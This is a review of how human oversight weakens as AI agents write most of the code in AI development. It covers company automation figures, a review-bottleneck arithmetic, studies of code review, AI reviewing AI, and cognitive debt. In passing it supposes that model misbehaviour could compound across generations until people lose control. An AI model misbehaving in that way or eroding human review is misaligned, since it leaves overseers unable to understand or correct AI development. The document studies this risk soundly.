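# Loss of human understanding and control as AI systems take over AI development: review, assessment, monitoring and governments' technical capacity

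## What is being handed to AI systems, and what oversight means

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of AI research and development, such as writing code and choosing experiments. The idea goes back at least to 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other frontier AI companies now use their best models to help build better ones, and their researchers often use a new model before it is released to the public.

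Observers disagree about how much this matters. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) summarises a closed workshop on the subject held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. According to the paper, some observers see the early stages of the loop that Good described, while others see a change about as dramatic as the move from machine code to modern programming languages. The workshop participants differed widely on how likely the extreme scenarios are, but they broadly agreed that such scenarios are possible and call for preparation now. They also shared a more immediate worry that as AI systems take over more of the research, people may understand and control less of it and have less time to respond to what it produces.

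Most of the recent change comes from agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. In 2023, engineers used chatbots to produce short snippets of code, which they copied into their own files. Today's agents edit whole files, run the code and pass hours of work to other agents.

### The four stages of the work

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI development into four stages: choosing research ideas, designing experiments to test them, running the experiments, and analysing the results. The design stage also includes writing and debugging code and building datasets. Toner and colleagues instead divide the work by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, decide which ideas should get computing power, and try to explain unexpected results. Research engineers write the code,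 watch experiments for crashes, and fix bugs. AI systems have advanced furthest in the engineers' work.

Besides writing code, agents produce training material for models. One employee of a frontier company told the workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments (simulated tasks on which a model practises), far more than he could have built himself.

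The clearest evidence on AI systems running experiments is a test that Anthropic repeats with every model it releases, described in its June 2026 paper *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic gives its model Claude the training code for a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness tests. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against reading 52 as a real-world training speed-up, because the multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Comparing models on the same task is sounder, though people had set both the goal and the measure of success in advance.

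AI systems analyse results by drawing charts and looking for patterns across many runs. Developers also use language models at very large scale to grade answers and filter training data, which once took human judgement. This use directly affects oversight, because people then judge AI systems partly on evidence produced by other AI systems.

There is less evidence on how well AI systems choose ideas. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, showed its models only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher's choice left room for improvement. On 127 other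 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time. So the models can often improve on a researcher's weaker decisions, which is a narrower skill than research judgement.

A more ambitious trial asked Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the percentage they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

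METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has provided an outside view of one company, Anthropic, after spending eleven weeks examining research there in the autumn of 2026. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers were still in control and used AI mainly as a research assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions, including that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Outsiders cannot fully retrace METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, as METR discloses in its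 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### The developers' own figures

Nearly every figure for the share of work that AI systems do comes from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic, which publishes the most, reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared codebase) in May 2026, up from low single digits before it launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The figure counts lines merged to production that Anthropic could trace to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the tracing has gaps and the remaining lines include auto-generated code that no person typed. Its leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code.

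The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, before listing its shares, credits Claude with more than 90% of contributions to the company's codebase in September, as Business Standard reported in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Infobae (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, noted that Anthropic does not define a "contribution", which might be a line, an edit or a bundle of changes, and does not disclose how much of the code reaches production without human retouching. The rise from 80% to 90% may therefore reflect growth, a looser definition, or both. Anthropic concedes in the prospectus that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. It also sells Claude Code, so the figure serves as advertising too. The legal risk of making false statements in a prospectus is a reason to doubt that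 Anthropic invented the figure, but it does not clarify what counts as a contribution.

Chan and colleagues cite Alphabet, Google's parent company, for the figure that AI accounted for 50% of Google's new code in early 2026. Anthropic's figure is 80% of "lines merged to production", which may not measure the same thing as "new code", so the gap between the two figures is a poor guide to which company has automated more.

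Counts of code also overstate how much faster the work goes. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. When it polled 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output over working without AI, and Anthropic thought even that somewhat high. Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup. Writing code is also only part of the job, and the parts that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole, a principle known in computer science as Amdahl's law. If coding fills half of a team's week and agents make it eight times faster, the same project takes 0.5 + 0.5/8,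 or about 0.56, of the original time, a speed-up of 1.8.

The prospectus gives a larger multiple, with the volume of code per engineer in the three months to September 2026 more than 45 times that of 2024. A rise from eight to 45 in one quarter would be extraordinary, and the two multiples may not measure the same thing. The earlier one describes the "typical" engineer, while the later one is an average, which a few people running many agents can raise a lot. The volume itself still matters for oversight, because even code that adds little value can contain faults and somebody has to check it.

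Anthropic's automation index, published on 17 September 2026, addresses more directly the question of who directs the work. It sorts AI research and development work by level of automation. At the level called "AI collaborates", people and Claude share the work. At the higher level, where Claude "leads", it carries out the work under human supervision. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, and more than 90% was at "AI collaborates" or above, according to 界面's *Anthropic披露AI发展指标* (2026), a report in the Chinese business press. Campbell (2026) also reported the 26% figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic's post on measuring the pace of AI development put the share that Claude led in February at under 1%.

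Together, the code figures and the index suggest that Claude writes most of the code while people still direct most of the research. Anthropic used its own models to make the index's ratings, which it acknowledges is a weakness. If the rating model distinguished collaborating from leading slightly differently, the 26% would change even if the work stayed the same. No outsider has published a check of how the model makes that distinction.

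In September 2026, in a post titled *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached the milestone of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI added that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed human intervention. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

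### Successor models and recursive self-improvement

A successor model is a new AI model built partly or wholly by earlier models. Some built partly this way already exist, since Anthropic told investors that it uses each version of Claude to help build the next. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. Anthropic uses the term only for cases where a system designs and develops its successor entirely on its own, and it says that this has not happened. In an essay on 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that no AI system can build its successor so far, though one might be able to soon. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* treats the essay with some scorn. On 10 November, Anthropic had declared that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace of progress. Zinner's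 *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reported that Anthropic based this decision on what it expects of future models, not on what it has seen from current ones.

In June 2026 Anthropic described three possible futures. In the first, which it thinks unlikely, the trend stalls and today's capabilities spread through the economy. This might happen because research judgement does not improve with more computing power, or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, AI systems do most of the development while people continue to set directions and judge results. Anthropic believes it is probably heading there, and already finds human code review a bottleneck. The third is full recursive self-improvement, in which computing power sets the pace and people mostly do oversight and verification. Anthropic is least certain how this one ends. Models might solve safety problems that people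 have not, or the occasional misbehaviour of today's models might compound from one generation to the next until people lose control.

### Oversight and the oversight gap

In two of these futures, the human role shrinks towards checking and deciding. Chan and colleagues' definition of oversight shows what this requires. A person or organisation has oversight of AI development to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it so that it produces the outputs they want. Neither understanding nor control is enough alone. A manager who approves every change without understanding any of them has some control, but it isn't informed, while an engineer who sees exactly what is wrong with a training run but has no authority to stop it has no control over it.

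The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight that is needed and the oversight that is achieved:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Oversight capacity is the expertise, staff time and tools available for oversight. It limits how much oversight an organisation can do but doesn't guarantee that any gets done, because the organisation may leave the capacity unused to save money or through negligence. A company with excellent reviewers and good monitoring software can still let a release go out unexamined. Counting reviewers or tools therefore tends to overstate how much oversight a company does.

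How much oversight is needed is harder to settle, because checking costs money and slows research, and people weigh these drawbacks differently. Chan and colleagues avoid this dispute by asking only what would increase or decrease the need. Their approach can show whether the gap between needed and actual oversight is growing, but not whether a given gap is tolerable.

Automation could narrow the gap in several ways. Agents free researchers from routine coding, which leaves them more time for oversight, unless they spend it making models more capable. Agents also leave logs and written reasoning that make their work easier to audit than a colleague's, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept. AI tools may come to check work better or more cheaply than people do, and more capable systems may make fewer mistakes. Programming languages are an encouraging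 precedent. They let developers write far more complex software than they could in machine-level instructions, and that software still behaves roughly as intended. But the precedent applies only to the extent that agents become as dependable as compilers, which translate programming languages into machine instructions and very rarely introduce errors.

Other effects of automation would widen the gap. Agents produce more code, experiments and decisions per week than people can, and all of it may need review. Their mistakes may be more frequent or harder to spot, and their results harder to follow. Companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing the work by hand. Faster progress raises the stakes of each decision while leaving less time to make it. If very few people run the research, fewer colleagues can object. Toner and colleagues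 expect oversight to decline on balance. They argue that close supervision is possible in principle, but that researchers already struggle to understand fully what today's systems produce, and competition pushes companies to move fast. Chan and colleagues stress how little data exists to test this forecast. For example, nobody knows how often human reviewers miss errors that AI introduces.

An invented example shows how unchecked changes can accumulate. A team merges 100 changes a week, and checking each one carefully takes half an hour, so it needs 50 hours a week for checking and has 60. Then agents triple its output to 300 changes a week, which would take 150 hours to check, but the team still has only 60. If it uses all 60 hours, it checks 120 changes a week and merges the other 180 unread. After ten weeks, its codebase contains 1,800 changes that nobody has examined. The table gives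 results for other assumptions.

| Situation | Changes a week | Minutes per check | Hours needed | Hours available | Hours spent | Gap in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 100 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| Output triples | 300 | 30 | 150 | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| Output triples, with a deadline | 300 | 30 | 150 | 60 | 40 | 110 |
| Output triples, with errors harder to spot | 300 | 45 | 225 | 60 | 60 | 165 |
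| Output triples, with better checking tools | 300 | 10 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 0 |

Capacity is 60 hours throughout. With a deadline, the gap grows by 20 hours even though the team loses no staff or tools, because people spend less of their time on checking. Better tools eliminate the gap, provided that a ten-minute check with the tool finds as much as the half-hour check did. Hours are also a crude measure of oversight because they reflect effort, not understanding. A reviewer who no longer knows the codebase will find less in the same half-hour.

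The actual ratio of agent hours to employee hours at Anthropic is higher than in the example, although an agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* puts the ratio in the research teams at 19 to one. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to make the agents' work visible and by monitoring it as it runs.

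## Human review of AI-written code

On most software teams, someone other than the author reads a change before it enters the shared codebase. Developers call this code review, and they call the proposed change a pull request. When an AI agent has written the code, the reviewer may be the first person to read it.

### From the agent's proposal to merged code

A typical change begins when a person gives an agent a task. The agent edits the files, runs the project's automated tests and writes a description of what it did. The person who set the task can read the code before opening a pull request, but often doesn't have to. The tests run again, and at many companies an AI reviewer adds comments. One or more colleagues then read the changed lines, ask questions and request corrections. The pull request's author revises the change, sometimes by handing the comments back to the agent, and the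 code is merged once the reviewers approve it.

People therefore have two chances to read the code, first when supervising the agent and then when reviewing its work. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) studied how this works at a large multinational software company. They interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on code and received 2,590 usable responses. Many reviewers suspected that the first reading had not happened. 49% said that code authors had been unable to explain or justify a change more often since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 26% said less often.

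Reviewers look for logic errors, security holes and missing tests. They also check that a change follows the project's conventions, doesn't rebuild something that already exists, and solves a problem worth solving. In the survey, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards these broader questions of design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed the shift, because AI tools now remove small errors before a person sees the code. Others made it to cope with more and larger pull requests than they could read closely.

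Faults are hardest to catch in code that looks right. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but damaged the way people nearly always view their email. The team noticed the damage only after merging the fix. Such a change can pass its tests, and spotting the fault takes knowledge of code that the pull request doesn't touch. When several interdependent pull requests are open at once, reviewers may be unable to tell from any one of them what merging it will do.

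Reviewers used to read a trusted colleague's code less closely than a newcomer's, but that makes little sense if they can't tell how much of it the colleague has read. One interviewee now reviews every pull request as closely as he would an intern's.

In a survey at one company, 56% of respondents said that keeping up with reviews had become harder, while 22% said it had become easier. 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. These are opinions, and only about 9% of the people invited took part. The survey and the interviews also disagree in places. Interviewees complained that code authors increasingly ignored their comments, but survey respondents more often reported the opposite, perhaps because the interviewees had unusually heavy workloads.

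### The arithmetic of the bottleneck

Amdahl's law shows why faster coding puts pressure on review. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a change takes ten hours: seven for writing the code, two for review and one for everything else. (All figures in this subsection are invented.) If agents make the writing eight times faster, the change takes 3.875 hours, which is about 2.6 times faster overall. Even if writing were instant, the change would be only 3.3 times faster. Review still takes two hours, but its share of the total rises from a fifth to more than half. Anthropic uses the same principle, Amdahl's law, to explain why human review has become a bottleneck there.

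Amdahl's law leaves out waiting. As agents produce more changes, each one also spends longer in a queue behind the others. In the simplest model of a queue, changes arrive at random, review times vary at random around a steady average, and the team works through one line in order. The average time a change spends in the system, from submission to the end of its review, is then

W = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

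with capacity and arrivals both counted in changes per week. Take the team from the earlier example, which can review 120 changes a week.

| Arrivals a week | Average time in the system | In working hours (40-hour week) | Changes in the system on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 weeks | 2 | 5 |
| 110 | 0.1 weeks | 4 | 11 |
| 115 | 0.2 weeks | 8 | 23 |
| 119 | 1 week | 40 | 119 |

A 15% rise in arrivals, from 100 to 115 changes a week, makes the average time four times as long because it cuts the team's spare capacity from 20 changes a week to five. The team needs that spare capacity to catch up after a busy day. A team can therefore run into long delays even when it has enough reviewers for the average number of changes arriving each week.

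Once arrivals exceed capacity, the formula no longer applies, because the average never settles. If 150 changes arrive each week and the team keeps reading every change with the same care, the queue grows by 30 a week. After ten weeks, a new change waits behind 300 others, a delay of two and a half weeks. The team can instead spread its 60 hours over all 150 changes, which cuts the time for each from 30 minutes to 24, or let 30 changes a week, one in five, go in with no human reading. A manager who watches delivery times will easily notice only the growing queue, because the other two options keep the work on schedule.

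### One company's attempt to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineering productivity, measured by merged pull requests per engineer, should double within a year through AI. The company supplied records covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

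To estimate the effect of AI on output, the researchers compared the monthly pull requests of 564 developers, each active in at least three months, before and after their first use of an AI tool. They used colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months, including 113 who never adopted the tools, to estimate how output would have changed anyway. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate attributes a smaller increase, about 1.46-fold, to AI use itself, because some of the rise occurred across the whole company at once.

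Total volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

The remaining human reviews also included comments less often. He and colleagues separated reviews in which a person wrote a comment from silent approvals, in which a person only clicked to accept. Reviews with a comment fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%, while silent approvals held steady at about half. Reviewers handled the extra load mostly by approving more pull requests without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but roughly doubled their silent approvals.

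Pull requests also took longer to merge for a while. At the peak, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge, and that figure fell in early 2026. But among pull requests that received a written human comment, the same measure peaked near 114 hours and then stayed around 73, above the roughly 63 hours from before the surge. The company regained its overall speed by sending fewer changes through careful review, and towards the end it was routing some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

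Unlike the estimate of output, the review figures have no comparison group. They track one company over time, and other changes there may have contributed to the decline in review. The company also adopted AI tools enthusiastically and set no limit on spending on them, so a more cautious firm might see less strain. Even so, the order of events closely fits the arithmetic, and human review could decline without anyone at the company deciding that it mattered less.

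### Review in open-source AI projects

Frontier AI companies do not publish comparable records, but many AI developers build some of their software in public. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined 2,135 repositories (online stores of a project's code) from 224 organisations. It compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents left detectable traces, with October 2025 to June 2026. It counted a pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks. It treated 42 "fleet" accounts separately because each had merged at least 300 pull requests in some quarter, a volume that suggests automation, though not necessarily AI.

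| Pull requests | Human review, March 2024 | Human review, June 2026 | The same, weighted by contributors | Human comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 78.0% | 78.8% | 78.2% | 1.82 |
| AI use detected | – | 71.2% | 78.1% | 1.44 |
| Fleet accounts | 48.2% | 19.8% | 43.9% | 0.80 |

When every pull request counts equally, people reviewed AI pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median monthly gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of core contributors instead. In an invented example, repository A has ten core contributors and repository B has one. Each has 100 AI pull requests, and people review 80 of them in A and 40 in B. Counting pull requests equally gives a review rate of 60%, while weighting by contributors gives 76%, because A then has ten times B's weight. The real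 gap likewise seems to come from projects where a few people produce many AI changes. In a typical contributor's project, AI code is reviewed about as often as other code. The equal count is still the better measure of how much code enters projects without human review.

Weighting also affects the figures for fleet accounts. In the 332 repositories that were active throughout, people still reviewed 43.6% of fleet pull requests in June 2026, so much of the fall to 19.8% reflects projects that joined the sample later. But fleet accounts' share of merged pull requests grew from 4.7% to 15.2%.

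Bodkin and colleagues put the most emphasis on a different trend, the fall in review comments per changed line. In early 2024 reviewers wrote about four comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026 the rate had dropped to 46% of that level for pull requests with no detected AI use and to 36% for those with it. Most of this drop comes from longer pull requests. Dividing the study's totals by the number of reviewed pull requests gives about 1.45 comments each in early 2024 and 1.1 in June 2026, with or without detected AI. Comments per pull request therefore fell by about a quarter, while the average pull request grew by two-thirds or more. Reviewers are clearly giving each line less attention, but some of the extra lines may be generated files that nobody needs to read. The "no AI" group also contains AI code, because the researchers could detect only tools that leave a trace.

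By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), another study of public code, found that in mid-2025 more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards the level for human-written ones, about 14%. Teams seem to have trusted agents' code at first and then begun to check it. But for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work, against 21.5% on the equivalent measure for human-written ones. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Counting the developer as the author is safer for judging oversight because, although the developer's check is useful, nobody else has looked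 at the code.

### Letting AI review AI

If agents write code faster than people can read it, the obvious remedy is to have agents review it too. An AI reviewer can read every line of every change within minutes, without getting tired. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer already reads each proposed change before it can be merged. Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and concluded that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of them before they reached users.

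That would be a real gain, since these bugs had got past skilled engineers. But while the figure supports adding AI review to human review, it provides little evidence about replacing one with the other. The sample leaves out the bugs that human reviewers caught, and an AI reviewer might have missed some of those. Anthropic also gives no count of false alarms, and no outsider has checked the analysis.

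Research on review agents elsewhere is less encouraging. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, studied 3,109 agent-written pull requests from a public collection. Among those with comments but no formal verdict, 45.2% of the 281 with comments only from review agents were merged, compared with 68.4% of the 1,176 with comments only from people. The researchers then searched the agents' comments on the 98 agent-only pull requests that their authors or maintainers had abandoned, looking for words that indicate a serious problem, such as a crash or a security hole. In 60% of these pull requests, at most 30% of the comments contained such words. The researchers conclude that noisy feedback contributes to abandonment, but their data can't establish this because they did not measure the noise in merged pull requests. People may also have ignored weak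 pull requests from the start and left them to the agents.

In Newman and colleagues' survey of developers, 78% said AI review had improved the quality of their reviewing and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet those who used it found it no easier to keep up with the volume, and if anything slightly harder. This is evidence against the idea that AI review alone removes the bottleneck, but it doesn't show that the tools slow people down, because heavy loads may drive people to adopt them. 54% of respondents said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried just as often that their own review had been insufficient after relying on AI.

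A second reviewer is most valuable when it catches faults the first one misses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a human reviewer and an AI reviewer each miss 30 faults in 100. About nine faults get past both if their misses are independent, but all 30 do if they miss the same ones, because the second review then catches nothing new.

Such overlap is a particular danger when the same model writes and reviews the code. Any fault that reaches review is one that the author failed to notice or fix. If the author misread the task or didn't know an unwritten rule in the codebase, a reviewer built on the same model may well make the same mistake. The reviewer's success at catching other people's mistakes is then weak evidence that it will catch its own. This further weakens Anthropic's figure, because the company describes the bugs as ones that its engineers wrote and missed, whereas Claude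 now writes most of the code.

Chowdhury and colleagues note that review agents often check code from their own provider, but they did not test whether these agents miss more problems as a result. So far, the evidence that authoring and reviewing agents share blind spots is indirect. Interviewees in the *Level Up!* study reported that AI misses context in old and very large codebases both when it writes code and when it reviews it. Some teams give their authoring and reviewing agents the same written instructions, so a mistake in the instructions would affect both. Running several agents or passes over one pull request was among the strategies respondents valued most, which suggests that additional reviews find new issues. However, some interviewees saw the passes turn up the same issues again.

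Human review isn't fully independent of AI. Of the respondents who described how they use AI in review, 79% use it to understand the pull request or to guide their reading. If the AI summary leaves out the dangerous part of a change, the reviewer may never look at it.

A more modest proposal is to keep people in the process and use AI to save them time. The strategy that respondents rated most helpful was for developers to check their own work, by hand or with an AI reviewer, before asking a colleague to read it. He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which changes may be merged without human review, and to track the code that people no longer read. The ratings are developers' opinions, and nobody has yet shown that these steps let fewer faults through.

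### What the usual measures can show

Most of these studies judge review by whatever the software platform records. The merge rate, the share of pull requests that end up in the codebase, measures whether work is getting through, but not whether reviewers were right to approve it, since careless reviewers approve bad changes as well as good ones. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the merge rate fell only from 91% to 85% while reviews with a written comment nearly halved. The low merge rate for agent-reviewed code in the study by Chowdhury and colleagues is just as ambiguous, because it would be a good result if most of the abandoned changes were bad.

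Revert rates are a closer measure of quality, because developers revert a change (undo it after merging) when something has gone wrong. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of pull requests that were reverts, and developers who made AI-labelled changes were not disproportionately likely to follow them with a bug fix. This is fair evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But the researchers estimate that AI use raised reverts per developer 1.4-fold and all pull requests 1.8-fold, so the number of reverts rose even as their share fell. Revert rates also miss faults that nobody has noticed. Customers complain when ordinary software breaks, but a fault in the code that trains or tests an AI model may crash nothing and simply make the model slightly worse or an experiment misleading. Bodkin and colleagues warn that such flaws may never be found, and that removing them from a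 finished model requires retraining it.

Comment counts show that a person engaged with the code enough to write something. But a reviewer can read carefully and find nothing to say, or leave five comments about variable names and miss a security hole. The number of comments may even fall for a good reason, if an AI tool has already fixed the small errors that people used to point out. A steep fall is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how many faults reviewers are missing.

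Chan and colleagues propose that developers look back at known defects and record how much human and automated review each one had received and how long it went undiscovered. This method misses every defect that nobody has found. A company could address this by planting known defects in a sample of pull requests and counting how many its reviewers catch, with and without AI help.

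## What developers and organisations stop knowing

Reviewers tend to catch more faults when they already know the code. On most software teams, people gained that knowledge by writing the code themselves. When AI agents write it, a team can end up with a system that works and passes its tests but no one can explain.

### How people come to know a program

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur made the classic case for learning by writing in his essay *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' own understanding, which he called a theory, rather than the program text. Someone who has a theory in his sense can do a task well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say what each part of the code deals with in the real world and why it takes the form it does.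 When someone asks for a change, that programmer can see how it resembles something the program already does, and therefore where it belongs.

Naur thought that nobody could fully write this ability down, because no set of rules can determine which similarities matter. Documentation therefore can't replace the people who hold the theory. Naur says the program "dies" when they leave, because nobody can change it intelligently any more, even if it still runs. Newcomers can acquire the theory only by working closely with people who have it.

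His main example was a compiler that one group had written and another group wanted to extend. The second group had the full documentation and could ask the first group for advice, but several of its proposals ignored facilities the design already offered. The first group quickly found simpler solutions. Years later, programmers working without the first group's help had undermined the original structure with patches.

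A few cases can't show that documentation alone never restores the theory of a program, and developers do take over old systems from the code and notes, slowly and with mistakes. Agents are still a concern, because people who accept an agent's code may not gain the understanding they would have gained by writing it.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had raised a related worry two years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), about people who supervise automatic machinery, such as industrial plant operators. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, mainly watching the machinery and taking over when it fails. People are bad at watching for long when little happens. They are also badly placed to take over, because skills fade without practice and an operator who has only been watching may not know what state the plant is in. The faults that need a human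 tend to be unusual, so the operator needs more skill than before, despite having less practice.

Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant may cope well because they used to run it by hand, an advantage their successors will lack. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training. Her argument applies less strongly to software, because a developer often has hours or days to find a fault, while a plant operator may have minutes. But it suggests that today's experienced engineers could make supervising agents look easier than it will be for people who never did the work themselves.

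Naur wrote about knowledge of a particular program, and Bainbridge about general skill. An excellent programmer may know nothing about the code an agent wrote yesterday, and someone who knows a codebase thoroughly may be out of practice at debugging.

### Cognitive debt

Software developers use the term "technical debt" for the future work caused by messy code and hurried design. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) adds cognitive debt, the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system, and intent debt, the lack of any record of the goals, constraints and reasons behind the system.

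Suppose a program that prepares training data discards every document shorter than 200 words. The rule could give rise to all three debts:

| | Technical debt | Cognitive debt | Intent debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the problem lies | The code | People's understanding | Missing or outdated records |
| What becomes difficult | Changing the system | Predicting what a change will do | Judging whether the system still serves its purpose |
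| In the example | Four files contain separate copies of the rule | Nobody on the team knows the rule exists | Nobody recorded why the limit is 200 words |

An agent could merge the four copies into one in minutes, but the team would understand the tidier code no better. Storey expects AI to reduce technical debt in this way while cognitive and intent debt grow. She describes a student team that stopped making progress in the eighth week of a course because simple changes kept breaking other parts of its product. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain how the parts were meant to fit together or why they had made certain design decisions.

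Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, give a definition that is easier to apply:

cognitive debt = understanding the work requires − understanding the person or team has

By this definition, a prototype that a team will throw away next week may have almost no cognitive debt even if nobody understands it, while a system that trains a company's next model could have a lot, because people will have to repair and extend it. The definition doesn't require any one person to understand the whole system, as long as the team can find someone who understands the part in question. Some researchers instead use "cognitive debt" to mean a decline in an individual's mental engagement or skill.

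Teams can run up this debt without noticing, because code that nobody understands may still work. Storey cites Shaw and Nave's finding that people who accept AI output with little scrutiny become more confident even when the output is wrong. The warning signs she lists include changes that produce results their author did not expect and teams that rely on one or two people to explain the system.

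### What the experiments measured

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI help makes it harder for people to learn a new skill. According to Anthropic's account of the research, they recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who had used Python at least weekly for over a year. None of them knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use an AI assistant while they built two features with Trio, then gave everyone a quiz.

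The AI group scored 17% lower, a gap of about 0.74 standard deviations. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, the average AI user did worse than about 77% of those who worked without AI. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. The newsletter Engineer's Codex reports that the largest gap was on debugging questions, which are the closest to the work of supervising agents.

How much people learned seems to depend on how they used the assistant. Participants who handed over the coding learned least, while those who asked it for explanations or asked it conceptual questions learned more. But participants chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn from the start.

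*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes other experiments, whose results are mixed. Contractor and Reyes ran a supervised test with 211 people and found the opposite of Shen and Tamkin's result. Access to an assistant raised later scores without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Fan and colleagues found that ChatGPT improved the essays of their 117 participants but made no detectable difference to how much they learned. In trials with a total of 1,222 people, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

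These results are compatible if the effect of AI help depends on how people use it. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the gains went mostly to people who had the assistant explain concepts, while people who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. AI help therefore puts learning at risk when it does the part of the task that would have taught the person something, and companies want coding agents to do that part.

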